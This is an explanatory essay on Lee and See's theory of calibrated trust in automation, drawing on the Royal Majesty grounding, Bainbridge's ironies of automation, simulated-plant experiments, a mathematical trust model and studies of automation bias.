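# Lee and See's calibrated trust in automation and its application to AI

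## Why people misuse or reject automation, and why trust was thought to matter

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John D. Lee and Katrina A. See argued that designers of automated systems should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, not simply for more trust. People who trust a machine beyond its capability tend to rely on it where they should not, and people who trust it too little tend to refuse useful help. The paper, published in *Human Factors*, a journal on how people work with machines, reviewed studies whose findings often seemed to conflict. It begins with three cases.

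The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Lee and See use this case to illustrate the error, but they describe it in one sentence, without identifying the flight or date or explaining how the error happened.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is much better documented, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. It ran aground near Nantucket at about 22:25 the next evening, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Within an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had worked loose, and the receiver had switched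 to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current while the displays still showed the ship on its track.

The officers had several chances to notice the drift. Early in the evening, the chief officer mistook a radar target for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where the GPS position had led him to expect the buoy. Glare on the water kept him from seeing the target itself. Lookouts later reported a yellow light and then several high red lights off the port side, but the second officer only acknowledged the reports. The bridge also had a separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, but he did not regularly check the GPS against it. Lee and See say the drift lasted 24 hours, but it was about 33 by the investigators' times.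 Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features as part of the probable cause, along with the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

In contrast, the paper mill operators whom the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988 rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Such failures are harder to notice because they may not end in an accident.

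### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Lee and See define automation as "technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This broad definition covers both an autopilot that steers and a display that only selects which data to show someone.

Lee and See call the two ways of going wrong misuse and disuse, terms they take from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 sorted the research on human use of automation under four headings: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead the operator to fail to monitor the automation or to make biased decisions. Lee and See add that people who misuse automation typically violate, without knowing it, some assumption on which it depends. On the Royal Majesty, the assumption was that the receiver still had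 a satellite signal.

Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold by weighing missed events against false alarms, but often don't account for how rare the event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases. A thousand checks then produce about ten false alarms and one true one. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is acting sensibly, but will also ignore the true alarm.

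The term abuse refers to designers automating a function, and managers installing the result, without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who have to work with it. These designers and managers may never operate the system themselves. The operator is left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The findings on training and design in the Royal Majesty case fit this description of abuse well.

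In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. A remedy that only increases or only decreases reliance therefore risks replacing one error with the other. Lee and See acknowledge that they simplify by writing as if people either engage automation or do not, although real systems have many modes and people rely on them to varying degrees.

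### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of why automating some of an operator's work makes the remaining work harder. A designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate every task that the designer knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

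Taking over from automation is hard because operators get little practice at manual control while the automation is running. An experienced process operator can move a plant's output to a new level quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has long been watching a controller may perform like a novice. Operators also forget knowledge of the process that they don't use often, and they lack a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill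 and a lighter workload than average.

Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers can make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself breaks.

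Bainbridge's more serious objection would hold even for a monitor who never tired. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". The paper is brief and contains few measurements, and its argument is strongest where the person has no independent source of information. The officers of the Royal Majesty had one, the Loran-C. The chief officer said that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00, but the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, was not in the habit of doing so.

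### How trust entered the research

An operator who cannot verify a machine's decisions must still decide whether to follow them. The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the controlling. In 1975, and again with R. T. Hennessy in 1984, he suggested that trust might mediate relations between people and automation as it does relations between people. Lee and See later spelled out this role, writing that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical and guides people's choices when the automation is too complex for them to understand completely.

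In 1987 Bonnie Muir turned the suggestion into a research programme. Muir proposed applying theories of trust between people to machines, and spoke of calibrating trust, or matching it to what the machine can do. One such theory came from research on close relationships, chiefly romantic ones. In that theory, trust rests first on a partner's predictability, then on the partner's dependability, and finally on faith. Muir expected trust in machines to grow through similar stages.

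Zuboff's field studies, which appeared the following year, gave the idea some support from real workplaces. Computerisation had moved operators away from the plant, and they lost the evidence they had used to judge it. One operator, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, told Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." Operators came to trust the new systems first through trial and error, then by understanding how they worked, and finally through a leap of faith. Those who had used computers before were more accepting. But it is hard to tell from field observations like these whether people resist a machine because they distrust it or for other reasons. Bainbridge had pointed to one such reason, which is that workers get much of their status from their skill and lose that status when their job is reduced to monitoring.

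When Muir and Neville Moray ran experiments on a simulated process plant, faith mattered early and predictability last, the reverse of the order Muir had proposed. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of it running. On this reading, trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in a fixed order.

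### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Researchers who borrowed the concept of trust inherited a long disagreement over how to define it. Some define it as an expectation about what another party will do. Others define it as a willingness to act. In the most widely used definition, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Still others define it as the vulnerable position that acting puts a person in.

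Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the individual's behalf. Because the definition refers to goals, trust matters only when someone depends on the agent for something. Uncertainty and vulnerability mean that the agent might fail and that the person would bear the consequences.

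The word "attitude" comes from a framework that the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein developed to explain behaviour in general. They held that beliefs form the basis of attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. An officer on a ship's bridge might believe that the GPS has been accurate on every previous voyage. This belief makes the officer feel confident that the GPS will bring the ship to port, and this feeling is trust. The officer then intends to navigate by the GPS, and reliance is the act of doing so without consulting the other receiver.

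It matters to keep the steps separate because factors other than trust affect the later ones. An operator's workload, understanding of the situation and self-confidence (confidence in doing the task without the automation) all affect whether the operator uses a machine. A researcher who defined trust as the act of using the machine would count the effects of these factors as trust, and could no longer ask how much of the behaviour trust explains. Lee and See summarise the relationship by saying that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

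Operators can have the beliefs, trust and intention that a designer would want and still not rely on the automation. For example, an operator may think highly of an automatic controller and intend to use it when a disturbance comes, but handle the disturbance by hand because setting up the controller would take longer than the time that remains. The same happens when there is enough time but engaging the automation takes more effort than it saves, and in that case leaving it off may be the right decision.

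Operators may also rely on automation they distrust because they have no alternative. Bainbridge notes that some failures, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within a few seconds, too fast for any human response, so the plant must respond automatically. An operator who doubts the protective system still depends on it. Social pressure can have a similar effect. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Anyone who measured trust by how long the automation stayed on would have recorded high trust on the nights when managers were there. The operators may also have preferred manual control for reasons other than distrust, such as keeping up their skills, and the hours of use could not have shown that either.

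People can also judge automation correctly and still act against that judgement. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, in which an operator misjudges the options, from action errors, in which the operator knowingly picks the option with the worse expected outcome. Better information about a machine's capability may correct an appraisal error but does little to prevent an action error, which limits how much misuse and disuse a designer can prevent by working on trust alone.

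### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Lee and See thought research on trust between people was a good foundation for studying automation, but they warned against applying its findings uncritically, mainly because automation has no intentions. The deepest grounds for trust between people are loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which all concern what the other person intends. An autopilot does have a purpose given by its designers, so a user can still ask whether those designers had the user's goals in mind. Lee and See add that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, and more so as machines become more sophisticated and take on human characteristics such as speech.

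Trust between people, unlike trust in a machine, is also mutual. Each person knows that the other is judging them, and may behave reliably to earn a good judgement. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues looked for an effect of this difference in 2000. Participants ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they believed was a second operator but was in fact the same controller. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but no such link appeared with the machine. Participants' trust in their partner, however, predicted delegation to the machine better than delegation to the supposed human. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people may see responsibility as shared when they work with another person, and as entirely their own when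 they work with a machine.

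## What it means for trust to match capability

People's trust in a machine helps determine whether they hand control to it, so it matters how closely that trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They plot the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse.

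Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust each function or mode of a system according to what it can do, rather than having one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in capability, whether from a fault or a change in conditions.

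### A worked example

Suppose that a system has three functions and that two people, Anna and Ben, use each of them equally often.

| Function | Success rate | Anna's trust | Ben's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ben's trust varies by only 0.02 across functions whose success rates differ by 0.45. His trust is 0.19 too low for function A and 0.24 too high for function C. If a researcher asked only for an overall rating, Ben would look as well calibrated as Anna.

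Ben's poor resolution can lead to either misuse or disuse, depending on how well he could do the jobs by hand. Suppose that he and Anna would each succeed 70% of the time by hand at any of the three jobs, that they know this, and that they delegate a job whenever their trust in the function exceeds their own success rate. Anna delegates A and B and does C herself, so she succeeds about 82% of the time. Ben delegates everything and succeeds 75% of the time, because he misuses function C. If they could instead succeed 78% of the time by hand, Ben would disuse A and B by delegating nothing, and would succeed 78% of the time to Anna's 84%.

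Ben ranks the functions correctly, but the differences in his trust are too small to affect what he does. If he trusted all three at 0.75, his trust would have no functional specificity. A person can also have good resolution without functional specificity, by trusting a good system much more than a bad one while trusting every function within each system equally.

In experiments on simulated plants that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it. People seem to differ in resolution, with some adjusting their trust a good deal as capability changes and others hardly at all. In one of the reviewed studies, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See raise the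 possibility, for further research, that people inclined to trust are better at adjusting their trust both up and down.

### When conditions change

Now suppose that function B identifies objects from camera images and succeeds 90% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog. If there is fog one-fifth of the time, the function's overall success rate is still 80%. Anna's trust of 0.80 matches that overall rate, but it is too low by 0.10 in clear weather and too high by 0.40 in fog. If fog doesn't affect her own 70% success rate, she could raise the overall success rate from 80% to 86% by taking over whenever there is fog. To do that, she needs trust with high temporal specificity.

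People may fail to make this switch even when the change is obvious. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants used a drone to look for potholes and could do the inspection themselves or leave it to the drone. When bad weather came, participants could see and hear it, and an indicator showed that the drone's reliability had dropped sharply. Those who received no further prompting relied on the drone as much as before, although they would have done better by hand. Participants who were cued to reconsider their trust were better at telling potholes from harmless patches in bad weather, most clearly when the cue was verbal, but the groups did not differ significantly in plain accuracy. The experimenters call the unprompted participants' behaviour overtrust, but they infer this from reliance, which can also persist out of habit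 or because switching takes effort.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found almost the opposite. Their participants identified colours with the help of an automated aid, whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but trust did not differ between the groups at any stage. Feedback may not be enough to make trust follow reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned immediately how well they had performed, but their trust still did not follow the aid's changing reliability. By Lee and See's definition, trust in both colour studies had low temporal specificity.

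### The missing units

The example of Anna and Ben assumes that a trust of 0.80 is the same quantity as a success rate of 80%, but the axes of Lee and See's diagram have no units. A person who rates their trust at 80 out of 100 may not mean that the machine succeeds 80% of the time. Someone else may know the success rate exactly and still choose 60 because a failure would have serious consequences.

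Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose to build the missing scale. They would measure trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, where zero means none and twice the number means twice as much, and test the measures in a game that a person and a robot play together. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues instead that judging the balance between trust and capability explains more about how and why people use automation than measuring it objectively would. But a direct assessment of calibration has to compare users' trust with independent evidence of how the system performs, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out. That study had no such evidence and asked users whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance, a question to which a user who trusts the system too much would presumably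 answer yes.

### What trust rests on

People need information about a machine's capability to bring their trust closer to it. Lee and See sort this information into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the automation works, especially whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and therefore whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See show that the bases of trust in fourteen earlier works, most of them about trust between people, can fit into these three kinds. Mayer and colleagues, for example, had listed ability, integrity and benevolence.

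The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty shows why one kind of information may not be enough. A record of accurate positions on earlier voyages is performance information. But no number of voyages with a good satellite signal would have revealed that the receiver falls back on dead reckoning when it loses the signal, which is process information.

People also use one kind of information about automation to infer another. An operator who has watched a controller for a month infers how it works, and one who knows what it is for infers how well it will perform. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator sees. Lee and See expect trust based on several kinds of information to be more robust than trust based on one, which may explain why trust in automation sometimes survives a failure and sometimes collapses.

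There is some evidence that people distinguish between the three kinds of trust. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated each kind on a separate scale. Changes in how well the system performed most affected the ratings of performance, while the presence of a fault most affected the ratings of process.

### How people take the information in

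Accurate information does not guarantee appropriate trust, because people have to absorb it. Lee and See distinguish three ways they do this. In the analytic process, people reason from evidence, for instance by estimating how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. This gives a useful standard for how much a person should trust a machine, but Lee and See doubt that trust usually develops this way, since even experts seldom make such calculations.

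The analogical process takes less effort. People trust a machine as they would others in its category, or they rely on a rule or the machine's reputation. Hearsay alone can influence this trust. Operators normally respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip understating the rate of false alarms counteracted the slowing. This kind of trust is fragile in abnormal conditions, because the category or rule may no longer apply.

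In the affective process, people respond emotionally when a machine meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an affective response and claim that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. They base this partly on a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues. Before healthy participants could say that certain choices were risky, they had begun to sweat slightly ahead of those choices and to avoid them. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they did not sweat in response to a large loss, and they chose badly.

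This evidence is about gambling, and it applies to autopilots only by analogy. Lee and See acknowledge that little work had addressed how interface features influence feelings. More direct support comes from cases where people's trust responds to things with no obvious link to capability. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on details such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A designer could therefore increase trust, even by accident, without giving users any reason to trust the system more.

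### The case for appropriate trust

Lee and See's main argument has three premises:

1. When automation is too complex for people to understand fully, trust guides whether they rely on it.
2. Trust that exceeds capability tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it tends to lead to disuse.
3. Design and training can bring trust closer to capability.

From these premises they draw their first recommendation to designers: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

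The third premise has some experimental support. When an interface used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. When pilots knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable, they divided their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. In research on air traffic control, training helped people match their trust in decision aids to the situations where the aids were reliable.

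Trust that matches an aid's capability does not guarantee good decisions. A user may correctly trust an aid to succeed 80% of the time but succeed 90% of the time alone. Following the aid every time would then lower the user's success rate by ten percentage points. To decide well, the user must compare the aid's capability with their own, and misjudging either can lead to the wrong choice. A user who succeeds 90% of the time but believes the figure is 70% will hand over the task because they underestimate their own ability, even if they judge the aid correctly.

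Lee and See accept much of this, and treat self-confidence as a particularly important influence on reliance. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation tend to work by hand. Their self-confidence can be badly wrong. In a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants trusted themselves more than an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) describes the opposite problem in experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

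The economists Caplin, Li and colleagues show that workers with well-calibrated beliefs about their own abilities make better use of AI assistance. A training course that taught users only about the machine would not help them judge their own abilities.

Whether to rely on an aid depends on more than an accurate comparison of success rates. A user who is right 90% of the time alone may still do better to delegate to an aid that is right 80% of the time if this frees attention for something more important. The user may also do better by combining their own judgment with the aid's, if the aid tends to be right where the user is wrong and the user can tell when that happens.

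### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Mismatched trust can also be harmless, because calibration improves a decision only when the error in trust is large enough to change it. For example, a user might believe an aid succeeds 95% of the time when it succeeds 80% of the time. If the user would succeed only 60% of the time alone, relying on the aid is the better choice with or without accurate trust.

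In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt and colleagues (2015) tested whether people with better-calibrated trust perform better with automation. Participants used an automated aid whose reliability changed in steps of five percentage points between blocks of the experiment, rising from 80% to 95% for some participants and falling from 95% to 80% for others. How well participants' trust was calibrated was only minimally associated with how well they did the task and whether they caught the aid's failures.

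This result is evidence against assuming that better calibration automatically improves performance, but it is weaker evidence about the cases that worried Lee and See. The aid was always at least 80% reliable, so a participant who misjudged its reliability by ten percentage points might often have acted the same way if their trust had been accurate. The mismatch was much larger on the Royal Majesty, whose officers trusted a receiver after its positions had become wrong by many miles. A stronger test would include functions or periods in which following the aid was clearly the wrong choice.

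Robert Hoffman and colleagues raised a different objection in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2013. They argued that people have to explore continually how far to trust a machine, rather than reach a level of trust and keep it, because machines and conditions change and a person may trust a machine for some purposes while mistrusting it for others.

Much of this is compatible with Lee and See, who allow for different levels of trust in different functions and hold that trust and use continually affect each other. But the objection is a reason not to treat calibration as something training can achieve once and for all. A course might bring every operator's trust to the right level by its last day, and a software update could make that level wrong a week later. Operators would notice only if they had a practical way to test the system during ordinary work, such as occasionally comparing its output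 with an independent source.

### Designing trustable automation

Most of Lee and See's detailed advice follows from the three kinds of information that trust is based on. Designers should show how the automation has performed and how this has depended on the situation. They should reveal its process by displaying intermediate results that operators can understand, or simplify its algorithms. They should also explain its purpose and the range of uses it suits, in terms that relate to users' goals.

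Training should cover the automation's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour and its intended use. It should also address gossip, since operators may learn more about a system from colleagues than from its manual. Lee and See want designers to evaluate the resolution and specificity of operators' trust as well as its calibration, especially where performance varies greatly with context. A single question about overall trust would not reveal the difference between Anna and Ben.

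Lee and See are wary of human-like speech because people who treat a computer as human may expect things that it cannot do. Other researchers had suggested that a computer that converses like a person would increase trust by giving the same social cues as a person does face to face. Small differences in speech can also matter, since people may comply with a message phrased as a command but not with one that only gives information. Lee and See do not rule speech out, and suggest that designers might vary how synthetic a voice sounds to adjust trust. They advise evaluating any human-like feature for its effect on appropriate trust, rather than counting any rise in trust as a success.

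Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which lets users judge well when to rely on it. Designers may have to choose between the two, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See argue that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice.

A less accurate system can produce better results if its users can tell when it is about to fail. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time, and its users cannot tell when it is wrong, so they always follow it. A simpler system is right 85% of the time, but its users recognise every case where it is about to fail and handle those cases themselves, getting 80% of them right. Together, the simpler system and its users are right 97% of the time (85% plus 80% of the remaining 15%). If the users recognise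 fewer than about 42% of the failures, the opaque system does better, even if they never override the simpler one when it is right.

Lee and See do not describe a case in which designers gained by making this trade, and they list the trade-off among the questions that need research. *Understanding Is Key* gives a reason for caution, since it takes the literature to be clear that the first requirement for useful automation is reliability, meaning both consistent functioning and competent decisions. Users who understand exactly why a system fails still have to do its work when it fails, and in the busiest moments they may not have time.

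## How trust changes with use, and how automation bias arises

Trust that is too high or too low can be hard to correct, because it affects how much an operator learns about the machine. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Operators who distrust an automatic controller tend to leave it off, so they don't see it work and have no reason to trust it more. Operators who trust it switch it on and see it work, which tends to raise their trust further. They also check it less often, and may miss occasional faults that would have lowered their trust.

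The loop can turn a small difference in people's trust into a large one. Suppose two operators each rate their own ability at 0.70, and a controller's capability is 0.90, but they can observe it only while the controller is running. One operator starts with a trust of 0.72, switches the controller on, and comes to trust it at close to 0.90. The other starts at 0.68, works by hand, and stays at 0.68. The difference has grown from 0.04 to about 0.22. Lee and See suggest this process may explain the large individual differences in trust that experimenters find, and operators' tendency to use either fully automatic or fully manual control.

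The feedback loop between trust and reliance is stronger when people can observe a machine only by relying on it. An air traffic controller can see what the radar shows even when not acting on it, but an operator can see how an automatic pump controller performs only after handing over the pump. Lee and See think this may be one reason why operators' trust in automatic pump controllers does not fully recover when their reliability improves. Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis also found that people who first met a system when it was unreliable trusted and used it less, even after it improved.

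### Trust on the simulated plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants run pumps and a heater by hand or through automatic controllers. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant, and he also published this line of work with Neville Moray. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Trust fell and then gradually recovered after a temporary fault. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

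In the second experiment, Lee fitted a statistical model to the operators' use of three automatic controllers. The model used each operator's trust, self-confidence, individual bias towards automatic or manual control, and previous use of the controller. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. These percentages don't show how much trust contributed on its own, because people often keep using a controller whatever they think of it.

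In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, which supports the other half of the loop. Muir and Moray (1996) found the same relationship in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. They also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error, perhaps because operators can learn to compensate for a constant one.

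Researchers agree less about what trust is based on as it develops. Muir and Moray found that faith comes first, but when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated their procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. That result doesn't fit Muir's original order either.

The replication had only 12 participants, all male students, according to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Unlike participants in the original experiment, they used automatic control more than manual control, so the two groups based their trust on different experiences. But dependability was again the best predictor when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with engineering students and when she applied the same framework to partly automated driving. She also found that failures had relatively little effect on trust in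 the plant, which is hard to reconcile with Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence lowered it.

### Putting the loop into equations

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model of the loop. It keeps an operator's belief about the automation's capability separate from the operator's trust, as Lee and See do. When the operator can observe the automation, and leaving out random fluctuations, belief B and trust T change from one step to the next as follows:

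B(n) = B(n−1) + b(C − B(n−1))

T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + sB(n)

C is the automation's actual capability. At each step, the operator closes a fraction b of the gap between belief and capability, and b is larger when the interface shows more clearly what the automation is doing. The parameter s sets how quickly trust follows belief, so trust has a lot of inertia when s is low. Both b and s lie between 0 and 1.

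Suppose belief and trust both start at 0.9, and a fault then cuts capability to 0.5. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.2, belief after one step is 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.70, and trust is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. Each later step repeats the calculation with the updated values.

| Step | Belief | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
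| 5 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

An operator whose self-confidence is 0.7, and who takes over when trust drops below it, relies on the weakened system for four more steps and switches to manual control at the fifth. By the second step this operator already believes the automation is worse than manual control, but trust takes three more steps to fall below self-confidence. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has low temporal specificity. With s = 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used, the operator would switch at the third step.

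The switching rule in this example is simpler than the one in Gao and Lee's model, where an operator changes mode only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.27 to match their data. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.7 would then keep the automation on until trust fell below 0.43. Trust in the example levels off at 0.5, so without random fluctuations the operator would never switch. The threshold matters because real operators seldom change mode within a trial. When Gao and Lee set it to zero, their simulated operators switched constantly, and the model accounted for only 6% of the variance in reliance.

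Once the operator has switched to manual control and can no longer observe the automation, belief follows a different equation and drifts back towards its initial value, whatever the automation's current capability. In Gao and Lee's simulations, belief closes 2% of the remaining gap at each step. At that rate, if the operator in the example switches at the fifth step, trust rises back above 0.7 after 37 steps. Under the simple rule, the operator would then switch the automation back on, even if nobody had repaired it. An operator who started with a low opinion of the automation would return to that opinion instead, and could leave a repaired system off indefinitely.

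Little evidence supports this part of the model. Gao and Lee tested the model against data from an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran the simulated plant while hearing either a sound linked to its state or meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. But every trial began under automatic control, so participants could always observe the automation, and the simulations made the same assumption. Gao and Lee also chose some of the model's values to fit the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and call for data from other tasks.

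The model also leaves out the effect of trust on learning, because b stays the same however much the operator trusts the automation. If trusting operators look at the displays less, they learn less at each step. With b = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the operator in the example would not switch until the eleventh step, and an operator who stopped looking altogether would never notice the fault.

### Omission and commission errors

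Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. The second officer of the Royal Majesty made an omission error when he failed to notice the ship's drift because the GPS gave no sign of it.

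*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. All of them knew that their ordinary instruments were completely reliable. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for an experiment with the same design and number of participants.

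The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching for 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. The aid announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenters warned its users that it could be wrong. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

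Skitka and colleagues write in their published abstract that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84. The aided students made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If each error on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on the rest, the students would have been better off without the aid. A student who followed the aid every time without looking at a gauge would have responded correctly to 88 events, almost the same as the aided students.

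In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify each instruction made a significant difference. Training students about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no significant effect on omission errors. Telling students only that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

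### Is overtrust the cause?

Overtrust does not seem to explain these errors, because the students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated the aid. On average, they thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. By these estimates, the typical student trusted the aid too little, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions.

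Trust may still explain why some students made more errors than others. According to Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought that the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. Two other beliefs correlated more strongly with errors. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made responses more accurate or that it relieved the user of responsibility. An operator may believe that an aid is fallible and still consider monitoring to be the aid's job.

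In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency, or inadequate monitoring of automation, overlap and that similar attentional processes are central to both. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for an operator's attention and the operator gives priority to the manual ones. On this account, omission errors happen because people aren't looking. Commission errors can happen for the same reason, or because people look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

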